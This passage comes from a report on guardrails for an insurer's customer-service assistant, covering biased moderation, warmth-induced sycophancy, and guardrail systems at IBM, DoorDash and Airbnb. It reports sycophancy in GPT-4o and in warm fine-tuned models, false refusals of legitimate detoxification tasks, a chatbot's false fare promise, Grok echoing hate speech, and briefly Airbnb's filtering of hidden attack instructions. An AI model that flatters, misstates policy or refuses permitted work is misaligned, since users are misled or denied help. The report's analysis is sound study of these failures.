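*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Most of the services often missed hate against disabled people. A service with both faults could block a Jewish customer who asks about burial customs and allow a contemptuous remark about a disabled customer. The services may have changed since 2024.

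Disabled participants in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) worried that filters against ableist abuse would also remove conversations about disability and activism. They disagreed with each other about what counts as ableist.

Refusals can also be unequal. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models refused to write hateful text about some groups but not others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the hate from abusive texts. The models wrongly refused more often when the abuse concerned nationality, religion or political ideology. A deployer that uses a model to rewrite text that fails a check could have the same problem, since the model may refuse to rewrite the texts that need it. *Position* (2026) points out that many fairness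 audits discard refusals as missing data, which hides such differences.

### Which remedies work?

Adding a definition to the prompt takes little effort, but its results vary. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight current systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the targeted community. The systems' agreement with the community was low (kappa of −0.10 to 0.30), and worst for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, and deployers can't correct this with a prompt because WildGuard doesn't let them supply a different policy.

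A longer prompt with definitions raised F1 on reclaimed uses by 0.11 to 0.27 for four of the systems that accept instructions, but lowered it for two others. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most on one slur, but it gave lower scores to derogatory uses as well as reclaimed ones, so it would probably miss more real abuse.

Unlike the shorter prompt, the longer one also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the writer belonged to the community. Some of the gain may therefore come from that information, which a deployed check usually lacks. The insurer could hardly set a filter by asking customers for their race or sexuality.

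When Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap in detecting hate against women remained. One model also began to miss hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't name.

**Balancing the training data** had the largest measured effect. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard American English, its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the difference, and even 1% of dialect text reduced it to about 0.1 points. But the filter was then almost perfectly accurate, which suggests the test was easy. The harmless requests came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, and the same language model had written the dialect versions for both training and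 testing. Real customers' messages would be much harder to classify.

**Using labels from the people concerned** helps somewhat. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), members of eight groups and outsiders labelled 6,822 posts, and they disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, except in posts about Asian people, where outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. A model trained on the members' labels beat the best competing model by 5.5%, and by 9% on posts shown within a conversation. The test posts came from the same synthetic source as the training posts, so the gain may be smaller on other posts.

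Developers probably can't leave this step until later. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that three fixes applied after labelling failed to restore accuracy on disputed texts. Recruiting insiders doesn't fully solve the problem either, because insiders also disagree with each other.

Explaining instead of blocking avoids some of the damage. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist wording with comments by trained members of the disability community. The participants agreed with both equally and preferred the model's, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. Explanations suit a tool that advises staff on their letters, but they wouldn't suit a grieving customer who didn't ask for comments on her wording.

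### When does a check serve inclusivity?

A check serves a group if it stops abuse aimed at them and leaves their ordinary speech alone. In romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged 23% of the hateful texts and 20% of the harmless look-alikes. Blocking what it flags would silence harmless speech almost as often as hateful speech, and would let most of the abuse through. The insurer would do better to send these conversations to staff who read Hindi, and shouldn't assume that an unflagged conversation is harmless.

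The insurer can also apply different rules to customers and its assistant. A customer may have good reasons to use a slur, such as describing herself or reporting what a neighbour called her husband, but the assistant almost never does. A strict check on slurs in the assistant's replies therefore does little harm, while the same check on customers' messages would mostly harm the people it is meant to protect. Ordinary identity words such as "queer" or "disabled" shouldn't trigger either check by themselves.

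None of these audits tested what matters most for the widow, whether a check recognises despair equally well in every language. In Arabic and Hindi, the guard models did worst on text like her remark, which contains no alarming word. Before relying on the check, the insurer could ask native speakers to write a few hundred such remarks in each language its customers use, and as many harmless ones about death, then count how many despairing remarks the check misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

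## Does a warmer tone make users safer, or only more trusting?

Suppose a check flags the widow's remark and the assistant treats her gently from then on. She writes, "My husband said the policy pays within two days. I'm counting on it for Friday's mortgage payment." The insurer actually takes ten working days to pay. The reply "You've been through so much, and yes, the money will be there by Friday" would score well for warmth, but she would probably believe it and miss her mortgage payment.

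### Trust and deserved trust

Trusting an assistant means acting on its answers without checking them, and that trust is deserved only to the extent that the answers are right. Future AGI claims that its tone metrics foster trust, but even if this is true, it doesn't show that the metrics make anyone safer.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and customers act on half of its answers, whether right or wrong. They act on 50 wrong answers. If a warmer tone leads them to act on 80% of the answers, they act on 80 wrong ones, even though the assistant is just as accurate. If the warmer assistant also gets 170 answers wrong instead of 100, they act on 136 wrong answers.

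The extra trust also has a benefit, since customers in the second case act on 720 right answers, up from 450. But in all three cases they act on right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their trust doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal this, so the deployer would have to compare the two rates.

People's preferences are a poor substitute for that comparison. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how models write, cites randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) in which validating replies changed who people thought was responsible and whether they intended to put things right. People preferred those replies.

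### What a cold reply costs

There is still a good case for tone checks. The chat logs on refusals suggest that a curt reply can drive away someone who needs help. A bereaved customer who feels dismissed may never mention her despair again, so no check can detect it.

Developers can accidentally make a model colder when they try to make it more truthful. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight current models balance truthfulness and warmth. A language model played the user in 500 invented conversations, sending five messages in each and adapting its pressure to the replies. Another model judged the conversations for two separate faults, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes or flattering them) and failure of acknowledgement (ignoring, distorting or dismissing what the user had shared, or overriding the user's choices).

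Under an ordinary prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy. Seven of them failed at acknowledgement in at most 5.5% of the 110 conversations that tested it. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic but failed at acknowledgement in 26.4% of those conversations.

When the prompt told the models to put accuracy first, all eight became much less sycophantic but worse at acknowledgement. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a balanced prompt that asked for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. These are the failure rates for two of them.

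| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: acknowledgement | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

Evaluators would choose the accuracy-first prompt if they measured only sycophancy, but would see little wrong with the ordinary prompt if they measured only warmth.

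The researchers tuned the balanced prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. They also favoured scenarios in which a DeepSeek model had failed, so the sycophancy rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The users were simulated, so the study shows that the accuracy-first replies were colder but not how that would affect real people.

### Training five models to be warm

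Warmth can also make a model less accurate. The main evidence is an experiment that Oxford researchers released in 2025 and published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The paper defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, which signal that it is trustworthy, friendly and sociable. By this definition, a warm model seems trustworthy but may not be.

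The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

To track how warm the models became, they used a metric based on the company a sentence keeps. As the earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), explains, it compares how likely a text is after words such as "The friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". In simplified form, the warmth of a text x is

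w(x) = log P(x | "The friend said") − log P(x | "The stranger said"),

where P is the probability according to GPT-2, an early language model. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer than the originals.

The researchers then asked the original and warm models factual questions from four tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models made more errors on every test.

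| Test | Questions | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 500 | 4.9 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

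Distressed and mistaken users fared worse. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sad remark to the question, but happiness and anger made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the Earth is flat, and 12.1 points when the user also made an emotional remark. The widow's message about Friday combines sadness with a mistaken belief.

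Ordinary safety tests would not have detected the rise in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but Llama-8b did as well on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models' replies were shorter, but the average rise in errors fell only to 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. This is fairly strong evidence that neither the conversations nor the training method caused the warm models' extra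 errors. However, the researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

### Does warmth itself cause the errors?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused most of the declines. They added a comparison that the Oxford experiment lacked by fine-tuning models on the original ChatGPT replies, with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

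Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones, by 6.3 points compared with 5.9, averaged over the three models and three of the Oxford tests (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA). Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to training on long chats, which they say makes a model worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone.

That can't fully explain the result, because the cold models in the Oxford experiment learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and largely kept their accuracy. Size may explain the difference. The cold comparison used only the three largest models, and the smallest model in that experiment was the only one to lose general knowledge. Perhaps small models forget facts under any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones lose accuracy mainly when the new style is warm. The tests also differed, since Shi and colleagues used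 multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave a model little room to soften an answer. To settle this, someone would need to train versions of a large model on warm, cold and original replies and compare all three.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is less favourable to warmth than their title suggests. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. A warm tone then barely affected accuracy on the three factual tests, but it lowered scores on MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

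| Model | Before training | Warm tone throughout | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The last two columns come from the same questions, so the tone of the replies probably explains much of the gap between them. But each score is based on only 125 test items, and in the first experiment the warm models scored higher on MASK than those trained on the original replies. On present evidence, warmth can make models less honest, but how much depends heavily on the model and the training data.

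An insurer that rents its model will usually add warmth through instructions instead of training. The Oxford researchers found that instructions had smaller and less consistent effects than training, although accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated wrong beliefs. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same warm instructions, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. Of the eight prompts they tried, the one with the best TriviaQA score told the model to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, which would suit the widow because her message contains both.

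A model can also overreact to distress. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary questions, the untrained Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The widow could likewise get a helpline number without learning when the insurer will pay.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

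On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger.

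The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

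Users' approval helped cause the fault and then helped hide it. If a model has been trained to win approval, a trial that measures approval can't show whether the model earned it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over personality or honesty problems, even when user trials look good. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and had been involved in several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

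### Grok's instructions on tone

Instructions about tone can change the content of a model's output even when they have nothing to do with warmth. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without prompting.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update, active for 16 hours, had mistakenly restored old instructions. xAI ran experiments to find which lines caused the abuse and identified three. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. The company concluded that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values for the sake of engagement and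 to echo the hate speech already in a thread.

This account may be incomplete, because PolitiFact cites a report that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In both versions, the company changed how Grok was supposed to talk, and the content of its posts changed too.

A tone metric that rewarded replies for matching the user's style would have scored some of the worst posts highly. The insurer would face a milder version of this risk if it told its assistant to mirror customers. A customer who writes furiously about a claims handler might get a reply that is also hostile to the handler.

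### How developers measure reliance and crisis replies

OpenAI now tests for signs of emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed such signs. It also estimated that 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

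The company writes guides that describe good and bad replies in each area. It then tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area, using language models to grade the replies. Clinicians separately compared replies from the October version of GPT-5 with replies from GPT-4o.

| Area | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, October GPT-5 | Reduction in bad replies since GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
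|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores imply that bad replies fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, far more than the clinicians found. The two methods use different baseline models, so their results don't contradict each other. But OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to grade it, so the automated scores partly measure how well the model learned them. The clinicians' figures probably better reflect how much the replies improved.

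Even the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies. If half the replies were bad, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. A deployer therefore shouldn't read much into small differences between models on these tests.

More recent tests check for danger that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. One of its six tests for users under 18 covers emotional reliance, and Astra did better than its predecessor on all six. Most of the card's safety scores describe the model without OpenAI's outer safeguards, so deployers still have to test the model with their own instructions and guardrail layer.

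### An upper limit and an accuracy check

Most tone checks set only a lower limit, so a reply passes if its warmth w is at least some value a. If software then picks the warmest of several drafts, or a developer keeps adjusting the instructions to raise the average score, replies can become more and more effusive. With an upper limit b, the software can rank drafts by min(w, b), the smaller of the two numbers, so that warmth beyond b doesn't raise the score. The rubric for teachers' feedback applies the same idea to one kind of excess by failing inflated praise.

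The insurer would need to choose its warmth metric carefully. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of paired replies, then checked how often various metrics picked the same reply as more empathetic. The friend-or-stranger metric from the Oxford experiment matched people's ratings only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That makes it a bad choice for checking condolences, though it doesn't invalidate the Oxford results, because empathy and warmth aren't quite the same thing.

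An upper limit on warmth can't catch the false promise about Friday, because an honest reply could be equally warm. To catch it, the insurer needs to check the same reply for accuracy. Software could pick out each statement about dates, amounts or cover, then compare it with the policy and the status of the claim. The insurer should run this check before the tone check, as in the fixed-order rule.

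The judge in Pulipaka and colleagues' study used two tests that would also work in a rubric. To detect sycophancy, it imagined deleting the strongest sentence in the user's favour and asked whether the reply's conclusion would change. Without "the money will be there by Friday", the widow's reply has no answer left, so the fault is serious. To test acknowledgement, it imagined removing the warm words and asked whether the reply still addressed this particular person. This reply would pass both tests:

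"I'm so sorry. Payment takes ten working days, so it won't arrive by Friday. Your lender may agree to wait, and I can write a letter today confirming that you've made a claim."

Without its first sentence, the reply still deals with the payment she is worried about.

Before launch, the insurer could write each factual test question in four versions (plain, with a sad remark, with a mistaken belief, and with both) and count the wrong answers to each. Some tests should continue for several messages, with the customer insisting that her husband was right, because 94% of the sycophancy failures cited by the judge in Pulipaka and colleagues' study came after the first reply. If a change of tone raises satisfaction but also raises the error rate for sad or mistaken customers, the insurer shouldn't release it.

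## What happens when these layers run in production?

If the insurer's checks pass these tests and the assistant goes live, customers' messages won't come with labels. The insurer will have to judge the layer by what it flags, what customers complain about, and what staff find when they read a sample of conversations. In their accounts of this stage, IBM reports what its checks flagged, DoorDash reports incidents among its users, and Airbnb mostly describes its methods.

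### IBM's OneShield

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail layer that IBM has run on its internal AI platform since late 2023. It typically handles thousands of requests a day from both people and other programs.

Each request goes to a set of small detectors that run independently and in parallel. Some classify the text, for example as self-harm, health advice or sexual content. Others pick out 13 kinds of personal data, or compare the text with confidential documents and trusted factual sources. A separate program called the policy manager collects the findings, then passes, masks or blocks the text.

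The policy manager can apply rules that no single detector could. For example, a policy can allow people's names and mildly rude language but block a sentence that combines a name with any hateful language. The insurer could require the reply to include a crisis line's number whenever a customer's message sets off the self-harm detector.

Only one detector covers respect, and it looks for hateful, abusive and profane language. None checks whether a reply is kind, suits the occasion or fits the reader's culture.

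The most useful figures come from InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit examples for training language models. OneShield checked more than 1,200 submissions and held back any it flagged until a team of about ten people had reviewed them. The team confirmed violations in 8.25% of all submissions, or about 99. DeLuca and colleagues don't report how many flags the team rejected, so the layer's overall precision is unknown. They also say OneShield greatly reduced manual work, but don't give the hours spent with and without it.

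They give more detail on the self-harm detector, which they tested on a prepared test set and on the three parts of the InstructLab submissions.

| Texts | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 96.0% | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructLab contexts | 37.5% | 100% | 0.24% |
| InstructLab questions | 29.6% | 100% | 0.32% |
| InstructLab answers | 35.3% | 100% | 0.18% |

The detector wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless texts in the real submissions than in the test set, but about two-thirds of its alarms were still false because hardly any volunteers wrote about self-harm. The perfect recall is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may rest on only 8 real cases. The simplest counts that fit the precision for questions are 8 real cases among 27 flagged texts. If the detector caught 8 out of 8, its true recall could be as low as 63% (the lower end of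 a 95% interval).

False alarms did little damage at InstructLab, where the volunteer only had to wait for a reviewer.

### DoorDash's SafeChat

DoorDash's SafeChat checks each message that customers and couriers send each other in the app during a delivery, before the other person sees it. It therefore deals with angry people, while the insurer has to worry about an assistant that is polite but wrong. But unlike IBM and Airbnb, DoorDash has reported a change in what happened to users.

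*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how DoorDash moderates messages in stages. In the first version, a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages and a fast language model cleared most of the rest. A slower, more accurate model scored the remaining 0.2% from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million data points from this system to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two stages.

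Pereira's *SafeChat*, a conference talk published in August 2026, reports a daily volume of more than 4 million chat messages, 400,000 calls and 200,000 images. The small classifier settled 99.8% of messages alone in the 2025 account, but only somewhat more than 90% in the talk. At 4 million messages a day, the language model would handle about 8,000 messages at the first rate and up to 400,000 at the second. DoorDash may have made the classifier more cautious in the meantime.

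Because the language model returns scores instead of a yes or no, DoorDash can match its response to the severity of the message.

| Message | Response |
|---|---|
| Swearing | Censor the word and deliver the message |
| An insult | Block the message |
| A threat | Block it and let the recipient cancel the order without paying |
| Anything more severe | Block it, cancel the order and warn the sender |

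The original scores covered profanity and harm. The team later noticed that most complaints reaching its staff were about disrespect, and added a score for that. An insurer could make the same mistake by copying a standard list of harms before finding out what upsets its own customers.

### How much did SafeChat reduce abuse?

In the talk, Pereira says that incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly half after the launch. In the earlier article, the 50% drop refers to incidents of low and medium severity, so it isn't clear that serious threats became rarer.

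Both figures compare the periods before and after the launch, with no comparison group of deliveries without SafeChat, so other changes at the same time, such as new safety features or a different mix of customers, could have contributed. The baseline is also uncertain because, according to CX Dive, DoorDash had already launched a version of SafeChat in 2022 that relied mainly on keywords. If that version was running in the "before" period, the fall shows the new system's improvement over keyword filtering, and the benefit over having no filter could be larger.

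It also matters whether the 50% refers to the number of incidents or to the rate per delivery. When the AI version launched in March 2024, DoorDash said it reviewed more than 1,400 messages a minute, or about 2 million a day. Traffic has since doubled, so if the number of incidents halved over those years, the rate fell by even more. Couriers may also have become less likely to report abuse, because they have less reason to file a complaint when they can drop an abusive customer's order without penalty.

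Some of the fall is probably real, since an insult that SafeChat blocks can't upset the person it was meant for. The share of the 50% that comes from SafeChat is unknown.

### Airbnb's support assistant

Airbnb's guardrails protect an assistant that talks to customers, so they are the closest match to the insurer's. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) cites analysts who say Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of support issues without a person in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before. Support costs per booking fell 17% in a year. These figures measure savings rather than safety, and they may not distinguish customers who gave up from those who got help.

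*How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk abstract, outlines the harm and security checks. Software first removes unusual encodings and other tricks that attackers use to hide instructions. Trained classifiers then check the customer's message and the assistant's draft for attacks and harmful content. The system also recognises repeat offenders across requests. It deletes blocked messages from the conversation history so that they can't influence later replies. The abstract gives no error rates or count of blocked messages.

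Two of these defences could work against the widow. If a crude check blocked her remark about seeing no point in going on, deleting it would also remove the context that makes her later question about her own policy alarming. If she mentioned her despair several times, the software might treat her as a repeat offender. The insurer should keep signs of distress in the history but not count them as offences.

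Airbnb handles tone separately. In *Eval-driven development*, Girme, Miller and colleagues recommend LLM judges for offline evaluation of qualities such as tone, both during development and on samples of live traffic. Their example is a rubric for short explanations of rental listings. The explanations should sound like "a friendly travel agent" and fail if they are too formal, too casual, too salesy or robotic, so the rubric penalizes too much warmth as well as too little.

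### From a written policy to a live check

The DoorDash and Airbnb accounts describe much the same cycle. A team chooses a policy, tests the check on labelled cases, runs it silently, switches it on, reviews samples of its output, and revises it.

Girme and colleagues advise teams to read about 100 outputs before writing any metrics, and to base the metrics on the faults they find. They then recommend that experts label 50 to 100 examples, including bad ones, and that teams adjust the automated judge until its percentage agreement with the experts is in the high 80s to 90s. In their worked example, which is partly fictional, a judge of factual accuracy agreed with an expert only 78% of the time because it penalised correct paraphrases. A clearer rubric raised this to 88%. That test used 60 examples, so the 95% confidence interval around 88% runs from about 78% to 94%, and the gain could be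 partly luck. Girme and colleagues say teams should settle any disagreement among the experts before automating anything.

DoorDash tests its checks on about 1,000 past cases. Pereira says the team tried larger sets, but the people labelling them stopped taking care. A thousand random cases would be little use for testing the insurer's suicide check. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a random thousand has a 61% chance of including none. The insurer would have to collect such messages deliberately or ask clinicians to write some.

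A silent run, often called shadow mode, works like Amazon's detect mode. DoorDash ran an image filter this way for two weeks, then had people review the images it flagged and a sample of those it passed. The filter raised too many false alarms, so DoorDash rejected it and chose a model with finer categories. Airbnb's silent runs exposed a configuration that would have blocked legitimate messages. DoorDash's software also monitored phone calls for abuse but took no action until reviewers found the results reliable.

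Once a check is live, the team needs a way to find what it misses. DoorDash learned from complaints that its small classifier was clearing abusive messages written in abbreviations, so the language model never received them. The team gathered examples and retrained the classifier, which is now in its ninth version.

Complaints work less well for the insurer, because a widow whose remark went unanswered may stop writing, while a courier who has received an abusive message has a clear reason to report it. To find cases like hers, the insurer would have to read conversations that no check flagged, starting with bereavement claims in which the customer suddenly stopped replying. In the Airbnb example, the software samples 5% of live traffic each day and a manager reviews the findings weekly.

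Airbnb's engineers can block a new attack before retraining a model, first with a text pattern and then with a new instruction to a language model. Later, they can block it with a trained classifier.

### Lattice and rules rebuilt from errors

Software can help revise guardrails. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own guardrails as instructions to a language model, then edits them based on their errors.

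The system started with 100 labelled conversations and simulated new ones from them. It broadened a rule or wrote a new one when the rules missed a harmful conversation, and narrowed any rule that flagged a harmless one. It also deleted rules that never fired, merged similar ones, and returned to the best earlier set whenever F1 fell. This reduced 23 rules to 6 and raised F1 from 82% to 93%. Building the rules took 46 minutes and cost about $20.

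The researchers then compared the rules with other systems on 652 new conversations, half of them harmful.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 95% | 32% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 82% | 93% | 87% |
| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Lattice leads Llama Guard partly because its 100 examples came from the same collection as the test, while Llama Guard applied its own list of harms. NeMo Guardrails is a fairer comparison because it used the same language model as Lattice, and Lattice leads it by four points.

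These figures also make the system look better than it would in production, because half the test conversations were harmful. With 90% precision and 93% recall on this set, the rules flagged about 10% of the harmless conversations. Broadhurst and colleagues suggest a customer service bot with 100,000 conversations a day as a possible use. If 0.5% of those were harmful, Lattice would catch 465 of the 500 and wrongly flag about 10,300 harmless ones. The team can set the system to favour precision, but they don't report results for that setting.

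In a second stage, Lattice adapted its rules to 100 conversations about ethics. It found 8 cases that a general safety check flagged but its own rules didn't, generated 24 harder variants, and made 5 changes. F1 rose from 86% to 93%. The published algorithm measures F1 on the same 100 conversations it searched for these cases, so the gain on new conversations may be smaller. The method also can't find a harm that both the general check and the specific rules miss. The tests used stored and simulated dialogues in English, so they don't show how the rules would affect live users.

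One of the rules that Lattice generated would help the widow, because it requires the model to flag conversations in which a user may be in distress and the reply lacks a proper referral to professional help. Another rule mentions unauthorised activities in prisons, presumably because of a training conversation on that subject. The insurer should have someone read such rules before using them and remove any that are irrelevant to its customers.

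### Two customer-service failures

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled in his favour in 2024. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses the case to discuss whether companies are responsible for misleading statements by their chatbots.

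The reply was courteous and contained nothing toxic, so tone and harm checks would have passed it. An accuracy check that compared the promise with the airline's policy should have caught the error, especially since the reply linked to the page that contradicted it. The false promise about the widow's mortgage payment is the same kind of error. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says chatbots commonly make it, filling a gap with an invented answer that sounds like policy.

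The other failure was a lack of care. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a public comment sent to New York City officials who were drafting customer service rules. The commenter had to yell at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message that staff needed to fill a prescription. A voicemail box would have been enough, since the commenter wasn't asking to speak to a person. The comment is anonymous and gives only one side, so it is much weaker evidence than a tribunal's decision.

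Every sentence the phone system spoke may have been polite, so to catch this failure, a check would have to cover the whole call and detect that the caller kept repeating the same request. The system could then take a message or pass the call to staff. By contrast, an ordinary hate check would probably have stopped many of Grok's antisemitic posts.

### Has anyone tested whether a layer reduces harm?

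None of these accounts includes a randomised trial or an independent evaluation of whether a guardrail layer reduced harm to users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of only 0.05% on live traffic and strong results in more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks. This is good evidence that the system resists attackers, but it doesn't measure harm to users.

In the abstract for *After It Works*, a talk due in mid-December 2026, Pereira says that DoorDash now ties its metrics to the reduction in incidents instead of model accuracy. That is a better target, but measuring it still requires a comparison group.

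DoorDash is large enough to run such a trial. DoorDash said in 2024 that more than 99.99% of deliveries involve no safety incident, so the rate is below 1 in 10,000. For rare events, the number of deliveries needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates without and with the system, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the system cut the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a trial would need about 470,000 deliveries in each group. A lower starting rate would require more. The company could use the launch of a new version for this, by introducing it in randomly chosen cities first.

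The insurer has far fewer customers, and it couldn't justify identifying suicidal people and then withholding help from half of them. It could still compare two kinds of help, as in the experiment suggested for blocked customers. Half could see a button to request a call, and the other half could get a call without having to ask. If the true rates of speaking to someone that day were 20% and 40%, the insurer would need about 80 customers in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

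## What can a deployer promise about its guardrails?

Even a successful trial would show only how often the insurer's layer works. The marketing department may still want to tell customers that the assistant never offends anyone and never gives a dangerous answer. Software can guarantee that some rules are never broken, but not others. A promise about tone has no definite meaning until someone defines what would break it.

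### When a perfect guardrail can exist

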